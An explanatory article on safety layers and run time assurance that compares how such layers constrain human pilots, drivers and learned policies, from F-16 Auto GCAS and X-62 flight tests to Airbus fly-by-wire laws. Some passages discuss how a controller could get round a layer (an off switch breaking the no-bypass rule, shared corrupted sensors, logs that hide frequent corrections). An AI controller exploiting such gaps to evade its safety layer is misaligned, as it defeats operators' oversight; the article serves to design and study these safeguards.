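# Should a safety layer treat human and AI controllers the same way?

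## What is a safety layer, and what does it mean for it to ignore who is in control?

A safety layer sits between a controller and the machine or computer system it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or changes any that would lead to harm. The controller may be a person, a conventional autopilot or a learned policy. A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that learned to choose actions through training rather than from hand-written rules. Aircraft, cars and robots have safety layers, and so do some AI agents that run commands or make payments for a user. Engineers also call these layers safety filters, safety wrappers or run time assurance.

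The same machine can have a human controller one day and an automated one the next, so designers have to decide whether its safety layer should treat the two alike. A layer is controller-agnostic if its response to a proposed action in a given situation doesn't depend on who proposed it. Engineering papers often assert this property in one sentence without discussing it further. But a safety layer does several jobs, and it can ignore the controller's identity in one of them while depending on it in another.

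### One action, from pedal to brakes

The architecture has three parts: the controller, the safety layer and the controlled system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial whose lead author works at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, illustrates it with a car heading for a wall.

Suppose the brakes can take 8 metres per second off the car's speed every second, and the layer checks the pedals ten times a second. The car is 60 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and the driver presses the accelerator. Before passing the command on, the layer computes where the car would be a tenth of a second later: about 58 metres from the wall, going slightly faster, and needing about 26 metres to stop. There is room, so the command goes through unaltered. Now suppose the driver presses the accelerator at the same speed but 26 metres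 from the wall. A tenth of a second later the car would have 24 metres left and would still need nearly 26, so a crash would be unavoidable. The layer therefore discards the command and applies full braking, and the car stops about a metre short of the wall.

The safe set contains every situation from which some available sequence of actions avoids harm indefinitely. The car at 26 metres is just inside it. The fallback is the action that the layer substitutes for an unsafe one, in this case full braking. An intervention is any change the layer makes to a proposed action. An override occurs when the controller defeats an intervention, as when a driver keeps pressing the accelerator and the car speeds up despite the layer.

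The calculation used distance, speed and pedal position, but not who was pressing the pedal. A learned policy sending the same command at the same distance and speed would get the same braking. Under suitable mathematical conditions, the protection holds for any controller.

Real layers work from imperfect sensors and models, so they sometimes change a safe action (a false intervention) or let through an unsafe one (a missed hazard). A wider margin around the wall reduces missed hazards but increases false interventions, and the right balance depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can reopen unnecessarily without much harm, since a delayed passenger can nearly always take the stairs, whereas failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious. They contrast this with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began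 fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014 and which takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. An unnecessary pull-up can wreck a mission, so the system's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", in that order.

### From factory upgrades to an aircraft standard

The idea took shape in factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described Simplex, an architecture for replacing control software while a plant keeps running. They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The usual protection against computer faults was to run copies of a program on several machines and take a majority vote, but this helps little with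 upgrades. An upgrade to a minority of the copies is outvoted, and an upgrade to a majority makes the system fail if the new version has a bug.

Simplex pairs a sophisticated controller that nobody can fully verify (show to meet its requirements) with a simple one that engineers trust. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. In one of Sha's examples, a patient recovering from major surgery presses a button to get morphine from a pump. Sha classes the patient as a component that is impossible to verify, so the pump has to be certifiably safe whatever the patient does. He puts human operators and highly complex software in the same category, as unavoidable components that a designer must plan around.

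Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name "run time assurance" to a 2013 study at the Air Force Research Laboratory. They credit work from 2015 with extending the scheme from a single control loop to mission planning for a whole fleet. Run time assurance appealed to aviation as a route to certification. Authorities traditionally want evidence, gathered at design time, that each component contributes to safe flight, and developers may be unable to supply it for a neural network autopilot. With run time assurance, they supply evidence for the parts around the network instead.

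The standards body ASTM wrote this into standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), and widened it in a second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard's term for the unverified part is the Complex Function. A safety monitor watches it, or the aircraft's behaviour, and commands a switch to a Recovery Function when a limit is near. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor, switch and recovery software must meet the level of assurance that the Complex Function would otherwise have needed.

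Engineers still use the pattern, and for much more than preventing collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to high-level driving commands, checking whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints on its remaining budget. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends it to conversation, with a hypothetical filter that changes an AI's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

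This literature explicitly includes humans among the unverified controllers. Hobbs and colleagues write that "the primary control may come from a human operator" and describe the assurance mechanism as "entirely agnostic to the underlying structure of the primary controller". Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, draw the controller as a black box that could contain a person or a trained neural network.

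A pilot can be the part nobody can verify in one design and the last safeguard in another. The scope of ASTM's 2021 standard allows for a human as either the Complex Function or a Recovery Function. One of its worked examples is a learning autopilot that falls back first to software and then to the pilot. Castrejon reports in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* that two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California also hand control to a human if the AI flying them leaves its permitted envelope. Nagarajan and colleagues left the special considerations of piloted flight to future work.

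### Four places where identity can enter

The tutorial that calls run time assurance agnostic uses Auto GCAS as its running example, but Auto GCAS's designers shaped nearly every feature of the system around a pilot.

First, a safety layer that ignores who is in control can still have assumptions about one kind of controller built into its test of what is unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Researchers calculated how much time had remained before a recovery would have grazed the terrain. From the results they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic pull-up with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The criterion does not refer to who is flying, and the system would pull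 up at the same point for an AI, but the number is based on when human pilots became uncomfortable. A system tuned this way would intervene unnecessarily on a learned policy that could reliably recover with half a second left.

How the layer corrects an action is a separate matter. Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots know this manoeuvre from training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the familiarity made them view the system more favourably. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two styles of correction on 83 people in a racing simulator. One filter left the driver alone until the last possible moment and then took over completely. The other began earlier and made the smallest change to the driver's steering and pedals that kept the car safe. Drivers preferred the gradual filter and felt more in control with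 it, and it was no less safe. A neural network has no sense of control to protect, but abrupt switching can still wear out machinery and jolt passengers, so some reasons for smooth correction apply to any controller.

Equal treatment is hardest to apply to the right to override the layer or switch it off. An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS manoeuvre, choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off, and the off switch helped to win pilots' trust. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a guarantee that survives any change of controller. One is a no-bypass rule, under which the controller must have no route to the machine except through the layer. The pilot's off switch breaks this rule, which the Air Force accepted, and giving a learned policy the same switch would break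 it too.

The switch also means that a false intervention can lead to missed ones. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off, leaving the aircraft unprotected from hazards the system would have caught. When the controller is a learned policy that can't turn the safety layer off, a false intervention only reduces performance, provided the fallback is itself harmless.

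Finally, a safety layer informs the controller and keeps records. Auto GCAS must notify the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, and must store data about each one. A neural network can't use a cockpit display, but its developers need the information in a log. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that take part in their own improvement, warns that logs must keep proposed and executed actions separate, since frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. A log of executed actions alone might show a robot that never hit anything, even though the layer had stopped it forty times that morning.

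### Three positions

A safety layer's test may ignore who is in control, because a car's stopping distance is the same for any driver. Other parts of the layer may need to take the controller into account, because the response to a correction, a switch or a warning light depends heavily on what the controller is. Designers disagree about how much of the layer should ignore who is in control.

Some people want the layer to ignore who is in control throughout. Mark Mote, second author of the run time assurance tutorial, told Castrejon that engineers can add a safety guarantee to any potentially unsafe system and "have to know nothing" about the algorithm at its core. In January 2019, Toyota announced such a plan for Guardian, a system meant to work with a human driver or any company's automated driving system. The practical case for this approach is strong. Hobbs and colleagues stress that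 engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. A layer that never uses the controller's identity also cannot misidentify the controller during a handover. The drawback is that the layer must apply the same override policy to a pilot and a neural network, and it is hard to see what policy would suit both.

In practice, a more common design is agnostic only in its safety test, even if it isn't called that. It uses the same physics for every controller but fits the corrections, switches and displays to whoever is in control. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues takes roughly this position when its pages on human interaction are read alongside its mathematics. However, the test is not fully separate from the parts fitted to the controller, and the 1.5 seconds is an example of this.

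The identity-aware position holds that even the test should take account of who is in control. Its best argument is that an action can be unsafe without making an intervention necessary. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it. An alert pilot in the same dive might have been about to pull up. What the controller will do next does not affect whether an escape remains, but it does affect whether the layer's help is needed. A layer with good information about its controller could step in sooner for an unconscious pilot and later for a skilled one, and make fewer false interventions without missing more hazards.

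The same safety layer may also protect a human better than it protects a learned policy, because the layer and the policy can share equipment that fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can fail along with the planner it supervises if both read the same corrupted camera stream, and *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about shared memory and power. A driver looking through the windscreen does not depend on that camera. Giving the layer its own sensors would remove much of the difference, and the layer still wouldn't need to know who is in control.

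The main objection to the identity-aware position is that it requires predicting how the controller will behave. Engineers built safety layers because they could not make predictions they trusted about either neural networks or people.

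## How can one safety layer guarantee safety for any controller?

A safety layer doesn't need to predict what its controller will request, because it only has to keep the machine in situations where it can still avoid danger. If the machine starts in such a situation, and the layer blocks every action that would take it out of them, the machine stays safe whatever the controller requests. Designers have to work out which situations qualify, and then decide what the layer should send in place of a blocked request. There are three common ways to choose the replacement. They make vehicles behave quite differently on the road or in the air, but nearly the same argument shows that all three are safe.

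### The safe set in symbols

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, where no harm has happened yet, from the smaller safe set, where harm can still be avoided. They imagine a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because nothing the driver does now can prevent the crash.

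To write this down, let x be the state, meaning the list of numbers that describe the situation, and let u be the command. For a car heading straight at a wall, x consists of the distance d and the speed v, and u is the acceleration, with negative values for braking. Designers look for a function h(x) that is zero or more inside the safe set S and negative outside it:

S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

The property they want is forward invariance, which means that a machine that starts in the set never leaves it:

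if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every t ≥ 0

Forward invariance depends on the commands the machine receives, so a set can be forward invariant under one controller but not under another. A set is control invariant if at least one permitted way of choosing commands would keep the machine inside it. The safety layer makes a control invariant set forward invariant by keeping the machine inside it, no matter who is driving.

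Take a car 40 metres from a wall, moving at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by a = 8 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 25 metres to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a) = 15 metres

The driver now asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s². A little calculus gives the rate at which the margin changes:

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a)

Full braking keeps the margin constant, because the car uses up distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks. Holding a steady speed reduces the margin by 20 metres per second, and following the driver's request reduces it by 25.

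Few machines have a safety margin that can be written as a one-line formula, so for an aircraft or a drone the layer usually has to simulate the fallback. It runs the simulation from the current state for a fixed number of seconds and checks that the smallest clearance along the way is sufficient. It also checks that the escape ends in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill, a hover or a level circle. If both checks succeed, the current state is in the safe set. A longer simulation can show more states to be safe, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its forecast becomes more sensitive to noise.

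A safe set found this way depends on the fallback. If the only fallback is braking in a straight line, the layer will treat a crash as unavoidable even when the car could easily steer round the wall.

### Switching at the last moment

The simplest method, and the one Simplex uses, passes a proposal if the next state would be in S and otherwise sends the fallback.

The layer passes a proposal only after checking that the next state is in S. When it refuses one, the fallback acts instead, and the designers chose S so that the fallback always keeps the system in S. Either way, the next state is in S, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

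A layer that checked the car continuously would let the driver accelerate for 0.58 seconds. The car would then be 28 metres from the wall, travelling at 21.2 m/s, and would need all 28 metres to stop. With no margin left, the layer would brake fully.

A layer that checks ten times a second has to act slightly earlier. At 0.5 seconds the car has 2.2 metres of margin, and another tenth of a second of acceleration would use more than that, so the layer brakes. Half a second later the car has slowed to 17 m/s, and a tenth of a second of acceleration would now use just under 2.2 metres. If the driver is still pressing the accelerator, the layer lets the car accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brakes again. The car stops about 5 centimetres from the wall.

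Engineers call this kind of flicker chatter. One fix is to latch the fallback, so that once it starts, it continues until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS does this, controlling the F-16 until its path is clear of the terrain. *Physical AI* also lists rules for handing control back among the things a switching layer needs for learned controllers.

### The nearest safe action

Instead of switching to a fixed fallback, a layer can look for the safe command that is closest to what the controller wanted.

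To leave the safe set, h has to fall through zero. It would therefore be enough to insist that h is never falling at the moment it equals zero, a result that goes back to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo in 1942. But a rule that comes into force only on the boundary gives no warning, and it is awkward to compute with. A control barrier function is a margin h that allows a stricter rule to apply everywhere in the set:

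dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, though any suitable increasing function of h will do. The margin may shrink quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of shrinkage approaches zero as h does. Among the commands that satisfy this inequality, the layer picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposal.

For the car, the whole calculation reduces to a cap on acceleration:

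u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α set to 2 per second, the cap is +4 m/s² when the car is 40 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, so the driver's +2 passes unchanged. At the same speed, the cap drops below +2 once the margin is under 12.5 metres. It is −4 at 30 metres from the wall and −8 at 25 metres, where the margin is zero. A smaller α would start the correction earlier and make it more gradual.

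When a safety layer adjusts several commands at once, it needs a definition of "closest". In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) adjust an aircraft's acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate together. They allow a weight on each because the three have different units and sizes. The weights can affect whether the aircraft mostly turns or mostly slows down, but every candidate set of commands must still satisfy the same safety rule.

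Another version of the method plans ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a miniature remote-controlled race car. At every step, the filter computes a short sequence of commands that keeps the car on the track and ends in a set of known safe states, roughly those in which the car is following the centre line under control. It makes the first command as close as possible to the one the controller proposed, executes only that command, and plans again. If such a plan exists now, one will exist at the next step, because the car can always continue the old plan and then stay in the safe set.

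Tearle and colleagues used this filter both with a person driving and with a neural network trained by imitation. The experiment ran on real hardware, though only with a small car on a small track. The filter accepts any desired steering and drive command, and its safety calculation has no term for the driver's skill or the network's training.

### Blending the proposal with the fallback

The third method sends a weighted average of what the controller wants and what the fallback would do:

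u = (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × fallback, with λ = exp(−βh)

The weight λ is close to zero when the margin is large and reaches one when the margin is zero. The constant β sets how small the margin must get before the fallback has a noticeable effect.

With β at 0.1 per metre, the fallback gets a weight of 22% when the car has 15 metres of margin. If the driver asks for an acceleration of +2 m/s² and the fallback is −8 m/s², the car gets about −0.2 m/s². With 5 metres of margin, the weight is 61% and the car gets about −4.1 m/s². If the driver holds the accelerator down all the way, the car stops about a quarter of a metre from the wall.

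The table gives the command each method would send, in m/s², when a controller travelling at 20 m/s proposes +2.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Switching | Nearest action (α = 2) | Blending (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | +2 | +2 | −0.2 |
| 30 m | 5 m | +2 | −4 | −4.1 |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A neural network that proposes +2 in these three places gets the same nine numbers as a person.

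A drawback of blending is that it interferes early. At 40 metres, the car would brake at 1.8 m/s² even if the driver only wanted to hold a steady speed, although it still has 15 metres to spare. A larger β would reduce this early braking.

In return, the method takes very little computation. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) wanted a filter for human-piloted drones that could run on a 10-gram microcontroller. Solving for the nearest safe action with a simulated escape normally took a desktop-class processor. Blending needs only the simulated escape and one multiplication by a weight, and it kept their drone inside a virtual boundary at over 100 km/h.

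They also compared the two methods on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end. The blend was about ten times faster to evaluate. When they tuned both methods to approach the limit quickly, the nearest-action filter began to oscillate there, but the blend did not. They concede that the nearest-action method is better at moving fast along a boundary, because the blend gives the pilot little control once the margin is small. This would matter for racing close to an obstacle, but hardly matters for keeping a drone inside a box.

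### Where the controller drops out of the proof

In the bottom row of the table, all three methods send −8. The car must pass through h = 0 before it can reach the wall at speed, and at h = 0 the driver's request has no effect.

Singletary and colleagues make this observation precise in the drone paper's proof for blending. The drone moves continuously, so its margin must reach zero before it becomes negative. At zero, the blended command equals the fallback, which keeps the drone in the safe set, so the drone never leaves it.

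A nearest-action filter needs a slightly different argument, because many commands may be safe at the boundary. For example, an aircraft flying alongside a no-fly zone can climb, descend or turn away without entering it. The filter applies the safety rule to the command it sends, so the controller's proposal can affect which safe command the filter picks but can't make it pick an unsafe one.

None of the three arguments depends on the controller's goals or skill, or on whether it is trying to crash. The guarantee holds whether a learned policy was trained with the layer running or first encountered it after deployment. It also holds when drivers dislike the interventions, as with the abrupt takeovers in Oh and colleagues' racing simulator.

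The guarantee still limits how abruptly the controller's commands can change. The theorem for blended filters in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) requires the proposed command to be locally Lipschitz in the state, which roughly means that a small change in the situation can change the command only in proportion. The command may also jump at particular moments, but only finitely often in any finite period. These conditions ensure that the equations of motion have a single solution. A neural network made of ordinary layers meets the Lipschitz condition, but a policy that switches between two fixed commands when a score crosses a threshold strictly speaking doesn't. This is probably a technicality in a digital layer, which holds each command constant for a fraction of a second.

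A more serious exception comes from attempts to make layers less intrusive. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that these filters usually judge a proposal by whether the fallback would still work afterwards, so they may override a controller that was about to do the right thing. For example, a driver may be heading towards a wall, planning to turn into a side road just before it. If the fallback is straight-line braking, the layer will brake at the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash, even though the driver would have turned off in time.

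Kim and colleagues review a method called gatekeeper that reduces the problem. It simulates the controller running for some seconds, followed by the fallback, and looks for the longest time the controller can run with the fallback still able to keep the system safe afterwards. They prove that gatekeeper does not override the controller in any state where the one-step switching method would not, and it may also avoid overriding it in other states.

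But simulating a controller requires a model of it. Engineers can copy a neural network and run it in the simulator, but they would have to guess how a driver would behave. A layer that simulates the controller could reasonably let a network continue towards the side road and stop a person who had sent the same command in the same place. It would be less intrusive because it was no longer controller-agnostic. To treat the two alike, a layer has to base its look ahead only on the command it has received, which means some unnecessary braking.

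### What the guarantee still assumes

Because the proof assumes nothing about the controller, it needs strong assumptions about everything else. The first is that the model of the machine is right. Suppose the road is wet and the car's brakes deliver 6 m/s², but the layer's model uses 8. The continuous switching layer lets the driver accelerate until the car is 28 metres from the wall, as before, and then brakes as hard as it can. The car now needs 37 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 10.6 m/s, or about 38 km/h.

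Hobbs and colleagues write that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models precisely. The usual remedy is to add a bounded error to the model and require safety in the worst case within that bound. If the designers allow for brakes as weak as 6, the car at 40 metres has a margin of 6.7 metres instead of 15. It will stop in time on a wet road, but on a dry road the layer will interfere with drivers who have plenty of room. An error larger than the bound still voids the guarantee.

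The layer also needs accurate, current data on the machine's position. At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old overstates the remaining distance by 2 metres, which is nearly the whole reserve that the layer checking ten times a second had when it braked. *Physical AI* calls for fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, and for enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching.

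A failed sensor is worse than a slow one. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its supporting systems and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed. This seems right with an alert pilot on board, who can keep flying without the layer. It is harder to defend for a learned policy that an operator trusted to fly only because the layer was there. If a sensor fails in that case, the flight should probably end or someone else should take over.

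The machine must also have enough power to carry out the correction. The car's margin accounts for this because the formula for h includes a = 8. This is harder to do for more complicated machines. The nearest-action filter that Molnar and colleagues designed for aircraft places no limit on the size of the command. They warn that clipping an excessive command to what the aircraft can deliver would lose the formal guarantee. They tuned the filter until its commands stayed reasonable in simulation, and left a proper treatment to later work. Blending largely avoids the problem, because if the proposal and the fallback are both within the machine's range, any average of them normally is too.

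Several limits can also conflict. A designer can combine an altitude floor, a fence and a minimum distance from other aircraft by taking the smallest of their margins as h. This helps only if a single action can respect all the limits at once, and Molnar and colleagues describe the general conditions for that as an open problem. Hobbs and colleagues mention a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground may pull up through a fence. A pilot would find that choice easy, but someone has to make it for the safety layer in advance.

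The guarantee can also depend on any controller between the safety layer and the machine. Molnar and colleagues tried a simpler filter that chooses a safe velocity and leaves the existing flight controller to follow it. The guarantee then doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network gives the commands, but their theorem requires the flight controller's errors to decay faster than the filter allows the safety margin to shrink.

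Finally, the machine has to start inside the safe set. At 20 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, the car's margin is −5 metres, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. The theorem does not apply to this car. Designers can make the layer apply the fallback whenever the machine is outside the set, to try to bring it back. Hobbs and colleagues note that once a collision is inevitable, a different action may do less damage than the fallback. The starting condition matters most when somebody switches the layer on while the machine is already moving, or when a disturbance knocks it out of the set.

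### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tested the blended method on a full-size aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that Lockheed Martin developed for testing flight software. They ran the test with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base and published the results in March 2026. The safety layer, called Guardrails, used a level 180-degree turn as its fallback. Over five flights the aircraft completed all 14 planned test points, many of which required the pilot to fly aggressively toward the limits.

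In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet. Starting just under 21,000 feet, the pilot climbed and tried to force the aircraft through the ceiling, then dived and tried to force it through the floor. The aircraft stayed within these limits throughout. The fallback's weight never reached one, so the pilot always had some control. The weight dropped quickly towards zero when the pilot turned away from a limit.

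In another test the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible vertical boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds. By this point the fallback had nearly all the weight, and the aircraft hardly rolled. The last test combined the fence, an altitude floor and a limit on load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and pilot in multiples of gravity. The pilot tried several times over ten minutes to break the limits, but the aircraft never crossed the fence or went below the floor.

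The load-factor limit of 0.2 to 4 g did not hold exactly. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured value overshot by a fraction of a g. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the team had not used it for this limit. They clipped the command at 4 g and relied on a model that was simpler than the aircraft's real response. Singletary and colleagues say a small buffer or a better model would remove the overshoot.

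The rest of the model was simple too. It treated the aircraft as a point flying without wind, with its nose always pointing in its direction of travel. The altitude and fence limits held anyway, which suggests that the method tolerates a fair amount of error, at least with limits set this far from real danger. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. No limit covered this hazard, and a safety layer protects only against the harms that its designers have written into h. The team now proposes limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

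Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the limit. As it sank, the blend gave the fallback more weight and the aircraft climbed, which returned control to the pilot, who pushed it down again. In the pendulum comparison, blending had the advantage of not oscillating at the limit, but it did oscillate in a jet when the pilot kept pushing. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by making the fallback take over more completely near the limit or by giving it a stronger manoeuvre. They decided against both because they considered it a high priority to leave the pilot adequate control there.

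That decision was about pilots, and the team also tuned the fallback partly from pilots' reports of how it felt. The safety argument would have held for a range of settings, and the team used human preferences to help choose among them.

The paper presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human and AI pilots, and an AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but these tests used only human pilots. The closest counterpart with a learned policy is a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the same aircraft. When the network flew towards another aircraft, the safety layer steered it clear. However, that layer was a nearest-action filter, and they reported only one encounter. The network had also learned to hold a steady course, whereas the test pilots were trying to defeat Guardrails.

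A fair comparison would require having a network trained to break through the limits fly the VISTA with Guardrails. According to the theorem, the limits would hold just as well. The bobbing near the floor might be better or worse, depending on how quickly the network reacted to each correction. The designers would have less reason to tolerate the bobbing, since they accepted it to leave a human pilot in control.

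## How do fly-by-wire aircraft limit the pilot and the autopilot?

Airliners had a safety layer between the pilot and the aircraft decades before the Guardrails tests. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire controls on the A320 in 1988. When the pilot moves the stick, computers calculate how far each of the surfaces that steer the aircraft should move, then send electrical signals to hydraulic actuators. These signals replace the cables or rods that would otherwise connect most of the pilot's controls to the surfaces. The same computers provide envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, angle, bank and load.

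The autopilot's commands also pass through these computers, so an airliner has one safety layer for two kinds of controller. A pilot can fly up to the outer limits, but the autopilot works within narrower ones. It disconnects if the aircraft strays too far or certain sensors disagree, and the pilot then has to take over, sometimes in an aircraft that has just lost its protections.

### What the stick commands

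Pulling back the control column of an older airliner raises the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by a corresponding amount. How sharply the nose then rises depends on the aircraft's speed, weight and balance. An Airbus sidestick instead commands a manoeuvre, and the computers find the elevator movement that produces it. As Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, explain, Airbus based its main control law on a quantity called C* ("C star"), which combines two things a pilot notices in a pull-up:

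C* = Δn + (V₀/g) × q

Here Δn is the extra load factor at the pilot's seat, and q is how fast the nose is rising, in radians per second. V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a steady pull-up of 0.2 g at 240 knots, the nose rises at about 0.9 degrees per second and both terms equal 0.2. At 140 knots, the same 0.2 g needs about 1.6 degrees per second, so the second term grows to 0.34. The formula therefore gives more weight to the nose's rate of rise at low speed. Airbus's version also varies this weight with airspeed.

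When the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers aim for no extra load and no rotation, so the aircraft roughly keeps its current path. This makes it easy to fly but removes a natural warning of low speed. If a pilot trims a conventional aircraft for 250 knots, it tends to return to 250 knots after a disturbance, and the pilot has to keep pulling to fly slower. An Airbus with too little thrust holds its path and loses speed, while the stick feels the same. US certification rules require the conventional behaviour, so Airbus had to show that its design was equally safe without it. Airbus did this with envelope protection, which restores the missing resistance near the edges of the permitted range.

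Boeing kept the conventional behaviour when it introduced fly-by-wire on the 777. Its control law, C*U, subtracts a term for the difference between the current speed V and the speed the pilot has trimmed for:

C*U = C* − K × (V − V_trim)

The constant K sets the strength of the effect. If the aircraft is too slow and the pilot isn't touching the column, the computers lower the nose until the speed recovers.

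### How a limit takes effect

Airbus lists protections for angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load factor, plus a function that adds thrust when the aircraft is low on energy. Angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, about 2 or 3 degrees for an A330 in cruise. Beyond a critical angle the wing stalls, meaning it rapidly loses lift.

When the angle of attack passes a threshold, the computers stop treating the stick as a C* command and treat it as a command for the angle of attack. A centred stick then commands the threshold angle, and a stick held fully back commands the largest angle the designers allow. That maximum is generally a little below the angle of greatest lift, so no stick position commands a stall. The filters in the previous section replaced or adjusted unsafe commands, whereas this protection changes what the stick controls so that the pilot can't give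 one.

Above the maximum operating speed, the high-speed protection adds a nose-up command and stops the pilot from pushing the nose down with the stick. The load-factor limit caps how many g the pilot can command with the stick.

Some of these functions depend on what the pilot does next. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe a flight over the North Atlantic in 2000 in which turbulence triggered an A340's angle-of-attack protection. With the stick centred, the protection held the aircraft at the threshold angle. That is sensible when an aircraft is running out of speed, but this one was in cruise, and another function had commanded full go-around thrust. It climbed at up to 6,000 feet per minute from 36,000 feet to 38,400, passing close to an A330 at 37,000. A slight push on the stick would have released the protection, but the pilots got no message that it was active and made no stick input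 for 18 seconds. This was an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its operator doesn't expect. It shows that the release rule was based on an assumption that someone would be there to push the stick.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

All these protections need reliable data, and the computers turn some of them off when too much equipment has failed. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes three levels of protection for the A330.

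| Flight law | When it applies | What protects the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No disabling combination of failures | All the protections |
| Alternate | Certain failures, or combinations of them | No angle-of-attack protection; some others remain in altered form |
| Direct | Further failures of backup equipment | No protections; the surfaces move in proportion to the stick and pedals |

Airbus says the normal-law protections remain available after any single failure. Since 2020 it has been adding more alerts and protections to alternate law, so the table describes older aircraft better than newly upgraded ones.

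The choice of control law doesn't depend on whether a person or an autopilot is flying. But, as with Auto GCAS, withdrawing protection only makes sense if whoever flies next can manage without it. The pilot then has to remember limits that the computers enforced a moment earlier. In direct law the pilot also has to trim the aircraft by hand, which Airbus pilots rarely do. Niedermeier and Lambregts conclude from the accident record that airline pilots don't perform well when the required procedure suddenly changes.

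The change from normal law to alternate law can make a correct habit dangerous. Airbus tells pilots to pull the stick fully back when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. In normal law, this gives the steepest climb the computers allow. In alternate law, without angle-of-attack protection, holding the stick fully back can stall the aircraft.

### The autopilot's narrower limits

Designers set tighter limits for the autopilot than for the pilot. On the A320 family in normal law, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank to 67 degrees, but the autopilot disconnects if the bank passes 45. In *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, said that an A340's low-speed protection would also disconnect the autopilot's altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to gain speed.

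Lauber was discussing a China Airlines Boeing 747 that nearly crashed in 1985. One of its four engines failed at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept holding height and heading, countering the uneven thrust with more and more aileron until it reached the limit of its aileron control. With the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet in about two minutes. The crew recovered it at around 9,000 feet, after a pull-out of about 5 g that tore off large parts of the tail. The autopilot's corrections had masked a growing problem from the crew, who were left with an aircraft that was almost out of control.

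An earlier handover would have given the pilots a flyable aircraft, which is a good reason for narrow autopilot limits. Those limits also make the pilot the autopilot's fallback, so the rule "disconnect if in doubt" is only safe with a pilot on board.

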